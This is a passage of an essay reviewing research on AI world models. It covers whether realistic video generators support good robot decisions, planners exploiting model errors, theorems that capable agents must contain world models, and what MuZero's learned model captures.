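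With real video, success on famous demonstrations is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules, since it may have seen hundreds of them in training. New experiments with surprising outcomes are more informative, especially in pairs that look almost the same but end differently. For example, a model could be asked to continue two videos of the same row of dominoes, one of which has a duck in the middle that keeps some of the dominoes from falling. Getting both right, over many such pairs and without hints in the prompt, would be strong evidence that the model does more than copy familiar scenes. A model that showed every domino falling in both videos would have learned only what rows of dominoes usually do.

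## Does realistic video lead to good decisions?

A generator that hasn't learned the laws of motion might still be good enough to base decisions on. If the most realistic video models also led to the best decisions, it would make little practical difference whether a world model was defined by what it generates or by the decisions it supports, because both definitions would cover the same systems. Several groups have now measured both realism and decision quality on the same models, mostly with robot arms.

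### Video scores and robot success

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, compared 14 video models on tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They scored the videos on 16 measures, from sharpness and smoothness of motion to the path of the robot's arm, and averaged these into one number. They also gave some of the models three jobs:

- As a *data source*, a model generated examples of a task, a second network worked out the robot's actions from them, and a robot policy trained on 25 such examples.
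- As a *planner*, a model generated the task being done, and the robot carried out the actions recovered from that prediction.
- As a *policy evaluator*, a model stood in for the simulator while a policy acted inside it.

The overall video score correlated strongly with people's ratings of the videos (0.825), less with the models' usefulness as data sources (0.600), and only weakly with their success as planners (0.360). Shang and colleagues conclude that high visual quality doesn't necessarily make a model useful.

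Those last two correlations are weak evidence because only six models did these jobs, on two tasks. With so few models, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the true relation could be strong or absent. The table lists the six models in order of image quality, with the robot's success rates at adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell.

| Model | Image quality | Data source, bottle | Data source, bell | Planner, bottle | Planner, bell |
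|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 0.23 | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 0.33 | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| RoboMaster | 0.35 | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.39 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| Vidar | 0.41 | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| WoW | 0.46 | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |

WoW had the sharpest images, was the best data source on both tasks and was the best planner on average. Among the other five models, image quality was a poor predictor of planning performance. All six were poor planners compared with a policy trained on real data, which succeeded 77% and 66% of the time on the two tasks.

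These tests didn't include Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, the two commercial models with the best-looking videos. Their videos matched the recorded path of the robot's arm poorly, scoring 0.12 each against 0.48 for CtrlWorld, a model built for robots. But CtrlWorld receives the robot's actions as input, while the commercial models receive only a written instruction and may show a different path that would also work.

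The evaluator test compared two models that receive actions. CtrlWorld's success rates for five policies closely tracked the simulator's. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 produced sharper images (0.45 against 0.35), but its success rates tracked the simulator's less closely. Both models overestimated how often the policies succeeded.

*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, added touch. In a task where a robot plugs in a cable, Genie Envisioner's predicted touch images were structurally more similar to the real ones than Vidar's (0.456 against 0.278). Yet the robot succeeded 70% of the time with Vidar and never with Genie Envisioner. Jin and colleagues think success depends on details such as the moment of contact, which an average over the whole image can miss.

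Accurate predictions do help, though. A robot controller given the true future observations succeeded at the bottle task 66% of the time, compared with 32% without them and 33% with their order shuffled. A fully accurate video would therefore be valuable, but it remains unclear how much an imperfect video's appearance reveals about its accuracy on the details that matter.

### Turning generated video into actions

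*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tests whether a robot could do what a generated video shows. A model receives a picture of the scene and a description of the task, then generates a video of a human hand or a robot arm doing the task. Software converts the movements into robot actions, and a simulated robot carries them out from ten different starting arrangements per task. The success rates for three of the tasks were as follows.

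| Model | Push button, hand | Push button, robot | Put on plate, hand | Put on plate, robot | Put in drawer, hand | Put in drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 40% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 80% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 100% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Wan 2.6 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5, trained further | – | 60% | – | 40% | – | 20% |

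The same videos all scored close to the maximum on PAI-Bench, a common test of whether videos look plausible, so its scores can't be used to identify the useful models. In one video, the fingers touched an object without gripping it, and the object rose anyway. In others, the robot's arm changed shape, so its hand seemed to reach a target that the real arm would have missed with its joints at the same angles.

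These results are weaker evidence against realism than they first appear. Wan 2.6, which also had the best image quality in WorldArena, was the best model overall at producing hand videos that a robot could follow. It did better than Wan 2.2, which suggests that better generators make more usable videos when the subject is familiar. Human hands are far more common in video than robot arms. For robot videos, training on relevant recordings helped most. With 50 recordings per task, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 rose from near the bottom to well above the commercial models.

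The software that converts video into actions could cause some failures. The researchers tested it on real videos of successful trials, and the recovered actions succeeded again about 97% of the time for hands and 96% for robots. The software is therefore unlikely to cause most failures, although a distorted arm in a generated video is harder to interpret than a real arm.

### A sharper video and a worse choice

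*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, from November 2026, compares individual decisions as well as whole models. In its main example, a simulated robot arm has to move its red tip to a target. A video model generates a video of each possible movement, and a planner picks the movement whose video ends with the tip closest to the target. An ordinary model produced a sharp video in which the tip reached the target, but the arm missed when it made that movement. After the researchers applied their method, the video showed a blurred arm with ghostly copies, but the planner chose the best movement available.

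The researchers attribute such failures to two things. *Model error* is how far the predicted values of actions are from the true ones, averaged over the mix of actions in the training data. *Support* is how well those data cover the actions the planner has to choose between. For a planner that always takes the action with the highest predicted value, the regret (the value lost by not choosing the best action) has this limit:

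regret ≤ model error × mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the planner's choices differ from the best ones, and it counts rarely recorded actions more heavily. For example, suppose a planner chooses a gentle push when a hard push would be better. If those are the only two actions, the mismatch is:

√(1 / share of hard pushes + 1 / share of gentle pushes)

This is about 2.3 if a quarter of the recorded pushes were hard, and about 14.2 if only one in 200 was. With a model error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is at most 0.12 in the first case but can reach 0.71 in the second. A mistake about such a rare action may not show up in the average error or in how the videos look.

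Nobody knows the best choices in advance, so this limit can't be calculated directly. The researchers instead compare the planner with each fixed action, such as always pushing gently:

margin = predicted advantage of the planner − model error × mismatch between the planner and that action

The model counts as trustworthy if no margin falls below zero by more than a small tolerance. The calculation uses only the recorded data, with some set aside to estimate the model's error. It assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the result. For a single decision, the test covers only actions with enough support in the data, so it can't rule out a better action that nobody has tried.

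The researchers tried this on a simulated robot pushing blocks around a table. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. The 22% of decisions that passed had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the 22% whose videos had the best pixel accuracy instead picked worse decisions than it rejected, with a regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26. Comparing whole models gave a similar result. The ordinary model's videos were much closer to real footage on a standard measure of realism (a distance of 22, against 80 for the researchers' method), but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

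When a model fails the test, the next step is to find the cause. Possible remedies are to give rare actions more weight in training, average more rollouts for each action, or collect new recordings of actions with too little data. The table shows average regret for four sets of tasks, grouped by how often the recorded behaviour departed from its usual action.

| Method | Departures in 0.5% of clips | In 5% | In 25% |
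|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New recordings only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Full method | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

When departures were rare, most of the improvement came from 300 new recordings. The full method's regret was 10–25% lower than that of the strongest rival method, which uses ten models to score each action cautiously.

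The researchers made useful actions rare, and their main model had only 28 million parameters. But the test also worked on CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video generator, where regret was 0.016 for decisions that passed and 0.245 for the rest. The measures of realism were automatic, so people's judgements might do better, though probably no one could have spotted the mistake in the sharp video of the arm. The study is good evidence that a planner can't use a video's quality to decide whether to trust it, but it doesn't show that realism makes decisions worse.

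### Video models that rank policies correctly

Realistic video models have done much better at comparing whole robot policies. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would see as a robot moved through a given series of poses. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin et al., 2025) compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded.

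The model also predicted what would happen in altered scenes. The researchers edited pictures to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then built the same scenes in the laboratory. The model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Its predicted success rates for the best policy correlated at 0.86 with the real ones, though the test covered only a few kinds of change.

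The model also exposed dangerous behaviour. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scene with props. Finding such a fault in a simulation is useful for decisions. But the simulations lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the robot handled something.

Other developers report even closer agreement. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.95 between results inside the company's GWM-1 model and real results across eight policies, and *RoboWorld* (Jeon, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations. These generators can clearly support some decisions. But they take robot actions as input, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of realistic pictures from the effect of learning what the actions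 do.

A high correlation can also hide large errors on unfamiliar policies. Quevedo, Liang and Yang tested an early version of the system now called WorldGym against a conventional simulator in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025). They used a policy that had supplied some of the training data, then made it worse by adding random noise to its actions. The top row of the table averages the published results for four groups of tasks.

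| Policy | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| A little noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| More noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Most noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

As Quevedo and colleagues point out, the model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. It also ranked the groups of tasks correctly for the original policy. But anyone who used it to choose among all four policies would have picked one that almost always fails. The top two might swap places in another run because the predictions are uncertain, but the model entirely missed the 0.58 difference between their true success rates.

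### Planning without pictures

MuZero plans well without generating images, so good decisions don't require realistic video. V-JEPA 2 is the best-known recent example. Its planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome has a representation close to that of a goal image. Yu and colleagues cite robot planning results from V-JEPA 2, a later version of it and the similar system LeWorldModel as evidence that photorealistic output is unnecessary. V-JEPA 2's developers measured how often robots succeeded, how close they came to the goal and how long planning took, and used decoded pictures only as illustrations.

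Wang and colleagues describe a longer line of such systems. One of them, Dreaming, took an earlier design that learned behaviour from imagined rollouts and removed the step that reconstructs observations. They conclude that a world model doesn't need realistic output if its internal state keeps the information required for decisions. But realism might still be a good sign in models that do make pictures.

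### When planning finds the model's mistakes

Yu and colleagues want researchers to report the exploitability gap, which measures *model exploitation*, where a planner's search tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates. This can happen even if the model's errors average out to zero.

Suppose a robot has a familiar way of clearing 100 cups that leaves 60 unspilled, and its model predicts this correctly. The robot also considers unfamiliar plans, each of which would actually leave 50 unspilled. The model's prediction for each unfamiliar plan is off by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cups. The results are as follows.

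| Unfamiliar plans considered | Highest prediction among them, on average | Cups that plan really leaves unspilled | Chance that the robot abandons the familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 16% |
| 10 | 65 | 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | Almost 100% |

Searching harder makes the robot more confident but leads it to a worse choice. With 100 unfamiliar plans, the predicted number of unspilled cups is about 75, but the actual number is 50. A more realistic generator wouldn't prevent this unless it also predicted the results of unfamiliar plans more accurately. Otherwise, it would just produce a more convincing video of a dry table for the chosen plan. In the November 2026 study, considering 128 actions instead of 16 reduced one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18 when useful actions made up 5% of the data. When they made up 0.5%, the ordinary model's regret didn't fall (0.75 with 16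 actions and 0.77 with 128).

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that even a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. Yet researchers seldom look for such failures. Yu and colleagues found almost no measurements of the exploitability gap in roughly forty works. The most common evidence in these works was how closely predictions matched recordings and how well the final policy performed, and many reported only those two. About a dozen checked whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly, and a few reported something related, such as the difference between predicted and true success for fixed rollouts. Yu and colleagues counted the measures listed in their own tables and didn't search every appendix, so they may have missed some cases.

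Learned models can still be useful for training despite exploitation. Jin and colleagues trained policies inside seven world models and then tested them in the true simulator. On a bell-clicking task, the best policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 44% before this training and 87% for a policy trained in the simulator itself. On a real robot, training inside two of the models raised progress on a bottle-lifting task from 10% to 25% with one and 30% with the other, in a small number of trials. However, the simulator results are the best scores reached at any point in training, so they leave out any later decline caused by a policy exploiting its model.

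Researchers have known some remedies for years. Wang and colleagues list methods that keep imagined rollouts short, so that errors have less time to build up, and methods that train cautiously when the agent can't collect new data. Both kinds limit how far a planner relies on doubtful predictions, without requiring more realistic video.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

A larger version of WorldArena would be a good start. With 50 models instead of six, a correlation of 0.36 between video scores and planning success would have an uncertainty range of about 0.1 to 0.6, which would rule out both no relation and a very strong one. The comparison should include the most realistic commercial generators and give every model the same robot recordings and the same information about actions. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) shows that large tests are possible. It includes more than 324,000 rollouts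 on eight tasks, but covers only seven world models.

Even a strong correlation between realism and good decisions wouldn't show that realism caused them, because developers with more data and computing power can improve both a model's pictures and its predictions. To separate the two, researchers could blur or sharpen a model's videos without moving any object, then introduce errors in how objects respond to actions without changing the picture quality. If only the errors about actions increased regret, realism would be at most a sign of a good model. Repeating the comparison for common and rare actions would show where realism stops being a reliable sign.

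Policy evaluators need a harder test. Researchers could train policies inside a realistic generator for longer and longer, run each one on a real robot, and report the difference between predicted and real success. If the difference stayed small for policies unlike any in the recordings, researchers could often judge a generator's usefulness by how realistic its video is. If it grew while the videos remained just as convincing, they could choose a policy only by running trials outside the model.

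## Does competent action require a world model?

MuZero and V-JEPA 2 plan without producing realistic pictures, but both use a learned model to predict the results of actions. *Model-free* agents have no such model. They learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and some are very capable. This seems to support Brooks's view that a machine can do without a model because the world is always there to consult. If so, a system could make excellent decisions and still lack the internal structure that other researchers look for. But if only a system that has captured how its environment works can decide well across many tasks, the two definitions apply to largely the same systems.

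### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) was an early attempt to prove that control requires a model. It came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a heating controller responds to the weather. In this example, the outcome is the room's temperature, which depends on both the weather and the controller's response. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictably it varies, is as low as possible.

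Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. Suppose a room stays at 20°C if the heater is on high in cold weather, on low in mild weather and off in warm weather. The controller then follows a fixed rule that assigns a setting to each kind of weather. If two settings worked equally well in the cold, a controller that switched between them at random would do just as well but be needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby called the fixed rule a model of the system.

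That is much weaker than the title suggests. The rule doesn't predict the weather or the heater's effect, and it doesn't have to distinguish cold days from warm ones. In a deep cellar that stays at 12°C as long as the heater is off, the best rule is "off" in all weather, and by this definition that rule is a model. The measure of success also rewards any constant outcome, so a controller that held a living room at 50°C would be optimal. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who said Conant and Ashby's paper had perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators, the needlessly complicated ones, aren't models.

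### Competence at many goals

A fixed rule can be enough for a regulator, which has only one task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) asks what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal instead of rewards, and its policy chooses actions based on that goal and what has happened so far.

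The simplest goals are to reach a given state or take a given action now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of parts in its longest sequence. For example, "Clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to the charger" has depth 3.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

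P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible policy)

where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Nothing else about the agent matters, including how it was trained, except that its policy doesn't choose at random.

Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can put goals to such an agent can estimate every transition probability in its environment. For a transition with true probability p, the error is at most

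√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose a gentle push spills a full cup 30% of the time, and a robot can always refill the cup and put it back. An investigator who doesn't know the 30% figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then push the cup ten times with at most k spills, or raise its right arm and then push the cup ten times with more than k spills. The robot's first movement commits it to one alternative, and a competent robot chooses the more likely one.

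| k | At most k spills | More than k spills | Better first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

The investigator raises k until the robot switches arms. A perfect robot switches at 3, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. This is exactly right partly by luck, since the robot would also switch at 3 if the true probability were 0.33. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.25.) With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 30, which narrows the probability to within about 0.01.

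The answer is less precise for a less competent robot. If δ = 0.5, the robot can choose the worse alternative when the two are fairly close, so it might switch at 2, 3 or 4.

Each push adds two parts to the goal. The first is getting to the full cup and pushing it, and the second is the required result. Counting the first arm movement, a goal with ten pushes has depth 21 and one with 100 pushes has depth 201. For p = 0.3, the theorem's limits on the error are as follows.

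| Failure rate δ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.145 |

By this measure, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 21. The measure is less informative about rare events. If a push breaks the cup once in 1,000 times, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 201 is 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the agent needn't have learned that the cup can break.

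Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents need a world model. Even if developers don't build one in, an agent that becomes good at long and varied goals will have learned one. The result doesn't apply to a video generator on its own, because a generator has no goals and no policy to query.

A sceptic can object that the proof assumes its conclusion. It relies on goals about how often something happens, and betting well on the number of spills requires knowing the odds. A robot that clears tables without accidents may never face such a goal. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) weakens the assumption by using goals with only two sequences to choose from. For example, if each push has a 30% chance of causing a spill, the robot should prefer three dry pushes in a row (34%) to one push that spills (30%), but prefer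 the spill to four dry pushes (24%). Those two choices alone put the probability of a spill between 27.6% and 31.8%.

These goals are simpler, but they still test the agent's knowledge of the odds. Nayebi (2026) accepts in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. "General" therefore has to mean competence at goals that depend on the transitions in question.

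### Agents that look one step ahead

If a goal must be met immediately after the first action, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to meet it. A robot that must have a dry table at the next step should push gently whether the risks of wetting it are 30% for a gentle push and 90% for a hard one, or 1% and 2%. Even if the risks were equal, a gentle push would be as good as a hard one. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at all such goals, the investigator can't use its choices to put any limit on a transition probability, or even to rule out 0 or 1.

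A system can make optimal decisions of one kind without a transition model, so being useful for decisions doesn't imply having one. Nayebi connects this important limit of the decision-use view with the weakness of the good regulator theorem. A constant rule can be enough for immediate control, but it fails when the agent has to coordinate several steps.

For very deep goals, the theorem assumes an unrealistic level of competence. An agent that loses 1% of the best possible success rate at each part of a goal keeps 37% of it at depth 100 and less than 1% at depth 500. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that no imperfect agent whose policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state can keep its failure rate within a fixed limit below 1 on goals of every depth. They expect real agents to have accurate models of only parts of their environment, much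 as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect local world models inside networks.

Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. In a 625-cell maze, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent consistently found a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. The check requires a good estimate of the true transition probability beforehand, so it can't be used to explore an unknown environment. But Lu and colleagues also proved that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent, so some outside check is necessary.

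### Agents that cope with a changed environment

An agent might also have to pursue the same aim after its surroundings change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied this for single decisions that don't affect the facts that determine whether they succeed, such as classifying an image. Someone intervenes on a variable in the environment, and the agent, knowing what has changed, has to decide well under the new conditions.

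Suppose an agent decides optimally after every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all tasks of this kind, one can work out from its decisions how all the variables that affect its success influence one another, and with what probabilities. Here too the method is to find switching points, this time by varying the mixture of interventions until the decision changes. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to decide well after such changes.

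Their result doesn't cover a robot that pushes cups, because the robot's actions change the outcome. The result also concerns a different kind of knowledge. If the state records whether a table is wet and whether the cloth on it is wet, a model could give the right probability for every combination after every push without representing which one wets the other. Those probabilities are enough for a robot with new goals in the same kitchen, but not for one that has to adapt when somebody replaces the cloth with a waterproof mat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

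Counterfactual questions require still more. Nayebi shows that even perfectly recovered transition probabilities don't generally determine their answers, for the same reason that no experiment with the button could reveal how the lamp was wired.

### When the agent can't see everything

All of this assumes the agent sees the full state, but a robot can't see inside an opaque cup. Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to policies that choose actions partly at random and to partly observed environments, provided δ is below one half. However, the goals still refer to the true state, so a blind robot could achieve one without knowing it had. In the proof, the robot only needs to choose the right first action and then move at random until the required events have happened. Cifuentes acknowledges that if goals referred to what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal while knowing nothing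 about its surroundings.

Nayebi's version is more informative here because it concerns predictions of future observations. It requires good performance only on average over a set of tests, not on every goal. Suppose half the cups are full, and a hard push spills 90% of full cups and no empty ones. The robot must bet on whether a hard push will spill coffee. If it remembers which cups somebody filled, it can win 95% of its bets. If it treats all opaque cups alike, it can't win more than 55%. A robot that wins more than 55% on average must therefore have a memory that distinguishes full cups from empty ones.

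Simple bets don't reveal the whole belief, though. A robot that puts the chance of a spill at 70% will bet the same way as one that puts it at 90%. Nayebi solves this by letting the robot choose between a bet on the spill and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance until the robot's preference changes.

### Tests on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Because these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model,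 but leaves open whether model-free agents have one.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) tested model-free agents that learn a value for each action in each state. As in value equivalence, an action's value should equal the average of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent normally learns these values from experience. Letcher and colleagues instead took the agent's values as given and searched for the transitions that fit them best. Several sets of transitions may fit the values for one goal, but the values for further goals can rule out the wrong ones, as the second value function did for the chute.

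In one test, a simulated arm with two joints learned to bring its fingertip to four positions. The values it learned were rough, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the recovered model of the arm's motion had an error of only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside this model. The policies were nearly optimal at three new goals, including reaching a set speed at each joint, although the original agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better almost always had more accurate recovered models (a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error).

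This is the best evidence so far that model-free training can store an environment's dynamics, but it comes from small, fully observed simulations, and the method works only for agents that learn such values. In one experiment, two agents learned to drive a simulated car up a hill, one with goals about position and the other with goals about speed. Their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different aims can learn similar models, but the shared error might also come from the extraction method used on both.

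### Recoverable models and consulted models

Saying that an agent "contains" a world model can mean that an outsider could work out the environment's dynamics from the agent's behaviour, or that the agent uses a model of those dynamics to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues claim only the first, writing that their theorem proves a model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use".

A printed list of the robot's bets, with "left arm" or "right arm" beside each value of k, shows the difference. Anyone could find the 30% risk by looking for the value of k where the bet switches. But a robot that followed the list would never use a probability or predict a spill. For the environment with 20 states and five actions, a list covering every transition with 100 trials would need about 200,000 entries, which a modern neural network could easily memorize.

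Letcher and colleagues' agents are somewhat like this robot. They choose the action with the highest learned value, and their design has no step that makes a prediction first. The arm's values contained enough information to plan for a target speed, but to use it, the researchers had to extract a model from those values and train a new policy in that model.

The best reply is that no list could cover everything a general agent can do. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that handles them all has to compute its choices from something much smaller, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. Letcher and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that, in some environments, a description of the dynamics can be exponentially smaller than a description of the best action values. This makes it plausible that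 very general agents consult a model. The theorem doesn't establish that they do, because its proof uses only a small set of goals, which an agent could have memorized.

The structural view requires more than being able to recover a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say a simple function must be able to read the model from the network's activations, and for a causal world model, the network's output must also depend on it. Querying a policy about hundreds of goals shows neither. Letcher and colleagues mention a study in which Bush and colleagues looked inside model-free agents and found evidence of forward models, which predict the results of actions. Studies like that can find a model the agent uses, and the Othello experiments show how to test for one by editing it.

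Richens and colleagues suspect that such tests are circular. They argue that an agent that responds sensibly when somebody edits its internal model must already have a causal model. But researchers measure the response rather than assume it. Othello-GPT could have kept choosing moves for the old board, which would have counted against the claim that it used the edited board.

An investigator could also test the robot without access to the network by giving it a cup that tips more easily, letting it push the cup a few times, and then repeating the questions. If the robot uses a stored probability, its switching points should all move together, even for goals it hasn't tried with the new cup. If it relies on memorized choices, it will have to relearn each one separately.

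## Is decision use a definition or only a test?

A robot that avoids spilling coffee on the table has passed a test of its model of cups. Someone who defines a world model by the decisions it supports holds that passing such tests is all it means to have one. If the robot passes by luck or from a memorized list of moves, someone who treats decision use only as a test can say that the result was wrong, but under the definition the robot has a world model because it passed.

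Not every supporter of decision use makes it part of the definition of a world model. Hou and colleagues do, because they count a model as a world model only if its predictions support work such as planning. Chu and colleagues use decisions to define a world model's value, so a model could have no value and still be a world model. The usual objections weaken Hou and colleagues' position more.

### Models that nobody plans with

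The weather model GraphCast predicts hundreds of atmospheric variables, then feeds those predictions back in to predict the next step. It has no planner attached. If a model must be in use for making decisions to count as a world model, GraphCast isn't one, and a robot's model stops being one whenever the robot is off.

Under a decision-use definition, a model can count as a world model before any planner uses it, as long as a planner would choose better by using it. Sugar in the packet is soluble in the same sense, because it would dissolve in water. Chu and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they require a simulator to be "decision-usable". They treat actual use in a planning loop as a separate matter, which is why a weather emulator can qualify.

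A weather emulator clearly has this capacity. Suppose a farmer can cut hay today and sell it for 80, or let it grow for another day. Waiting brings 100 if tomorrow is dry and 40 if it rains, so on average

value of waiting = 100 − 60 × P(rain)

The farmer should wait if the chance of rain is below one in three. A forecast of 20% makes waiting worth 88, and a forecast of 50% makes it worth 70. The farmer can use the emulator even though it doesn't model hay or take actions as input, because cutting hay doesn't change the weather. But a company that seeds clouds wants to know how much more rain will fall if it seeds, and an emulator with no input for seeding gives the same forecast either way.

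Almost everything has the capacity to support decisions. A bus timetable predicts the future and helps people decide when to leave home, but nobody calls it a world model. To exclude it, supporters of a definition based on capacity need a further requirement. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* proposes reserving the term for systems that keep an internal representation of a state, model how it changes (under interventions, where those are relevant) and make testable predictions. GraphCast plausibly qualifies, although the paper calls it "not an agentic world model" because it neither chooses interventions nor acts on its forecasts. A timetable has no state to update, so these criteria exclude it without referring to decisions.

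So the objection rules out defining a world model by whether it is actually used for decisions. With help from the structural view, we can still define it by whether it could be used that way. Some supporters of this definition may not like that they can't dismiss a video generator just because its maker sells it to film studios. Someone has to attach a planner to the generator and test whether the planner's choices improve.

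### What MuZero's model learns

Critics also make the opposite complaint, that decision use counts too many systems as world models. The usual example is MuZero, which plays so well that its learned model looks like a clear case of a world model that supports decisions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined that model separately from the rest of the program.

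The researchers trained MuZero agents on three games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Atari's *Breakout*. They then compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a series of moves with the rewards the game would really give. In the pole game, they checked all 256 possible series of eight moves. The predictions were almost perfect one or two moves ahead. The errors grew with every further step, even for the moves MuZero was most likely to make, and they were larger for unlikely moves. In the pole and landing games, models saved early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. Searching an early model more deeply would therefore have been a poor way to discover those policies.

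MuZero plays so well with such a model partly because a second network, the *policy prior*, suggests promising moves before the search begins. He et al. ran the search with and without these suggestions. In both cases, they used random play inside the model instead of the network that normally estimates how good a position is, so that the results would depend more on the model.

| | Pole on a cart | Spacecraft landing | *Breakout* |
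|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps per agent | 100,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Longest prediction tested against MuZero's own play | 10 moves | 10 moves | 5 moves |
| Search without suggestions | Partly works, but far worse than with the true rules | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| Search with suggestions, compared with following them directly | Better | Better | No better |

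The suggestions steer the search towards moves that the model predicts well. This fits Grimm and colleagues' proof, which connects MuZero's training to value equivalence for the policy that collected the data, not for every policy the agent might consider.

A critic can fairly say that MuZero makes good decisions with a model that is wrong about many of the actions it could take. A supporter can answer that the model should not be judged by the whole program's score. Wang and colleagues' test compares results with and without the model, and in *Breakout* the model added nothing to the suggestions once the position estimates were removed. Applied carefully, the definition would not count this model as supporting that search. In the landing game, the model passes only with the suggestions.

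I would not stretch these results far beyond MuZero.

These results cover one algorithm and three games without chance events, and He et al. caution that methods with extra training signals may behave differently. The complete program, with its position estimates restored, did play much better than one using only the suggestions.

### A table with every answer

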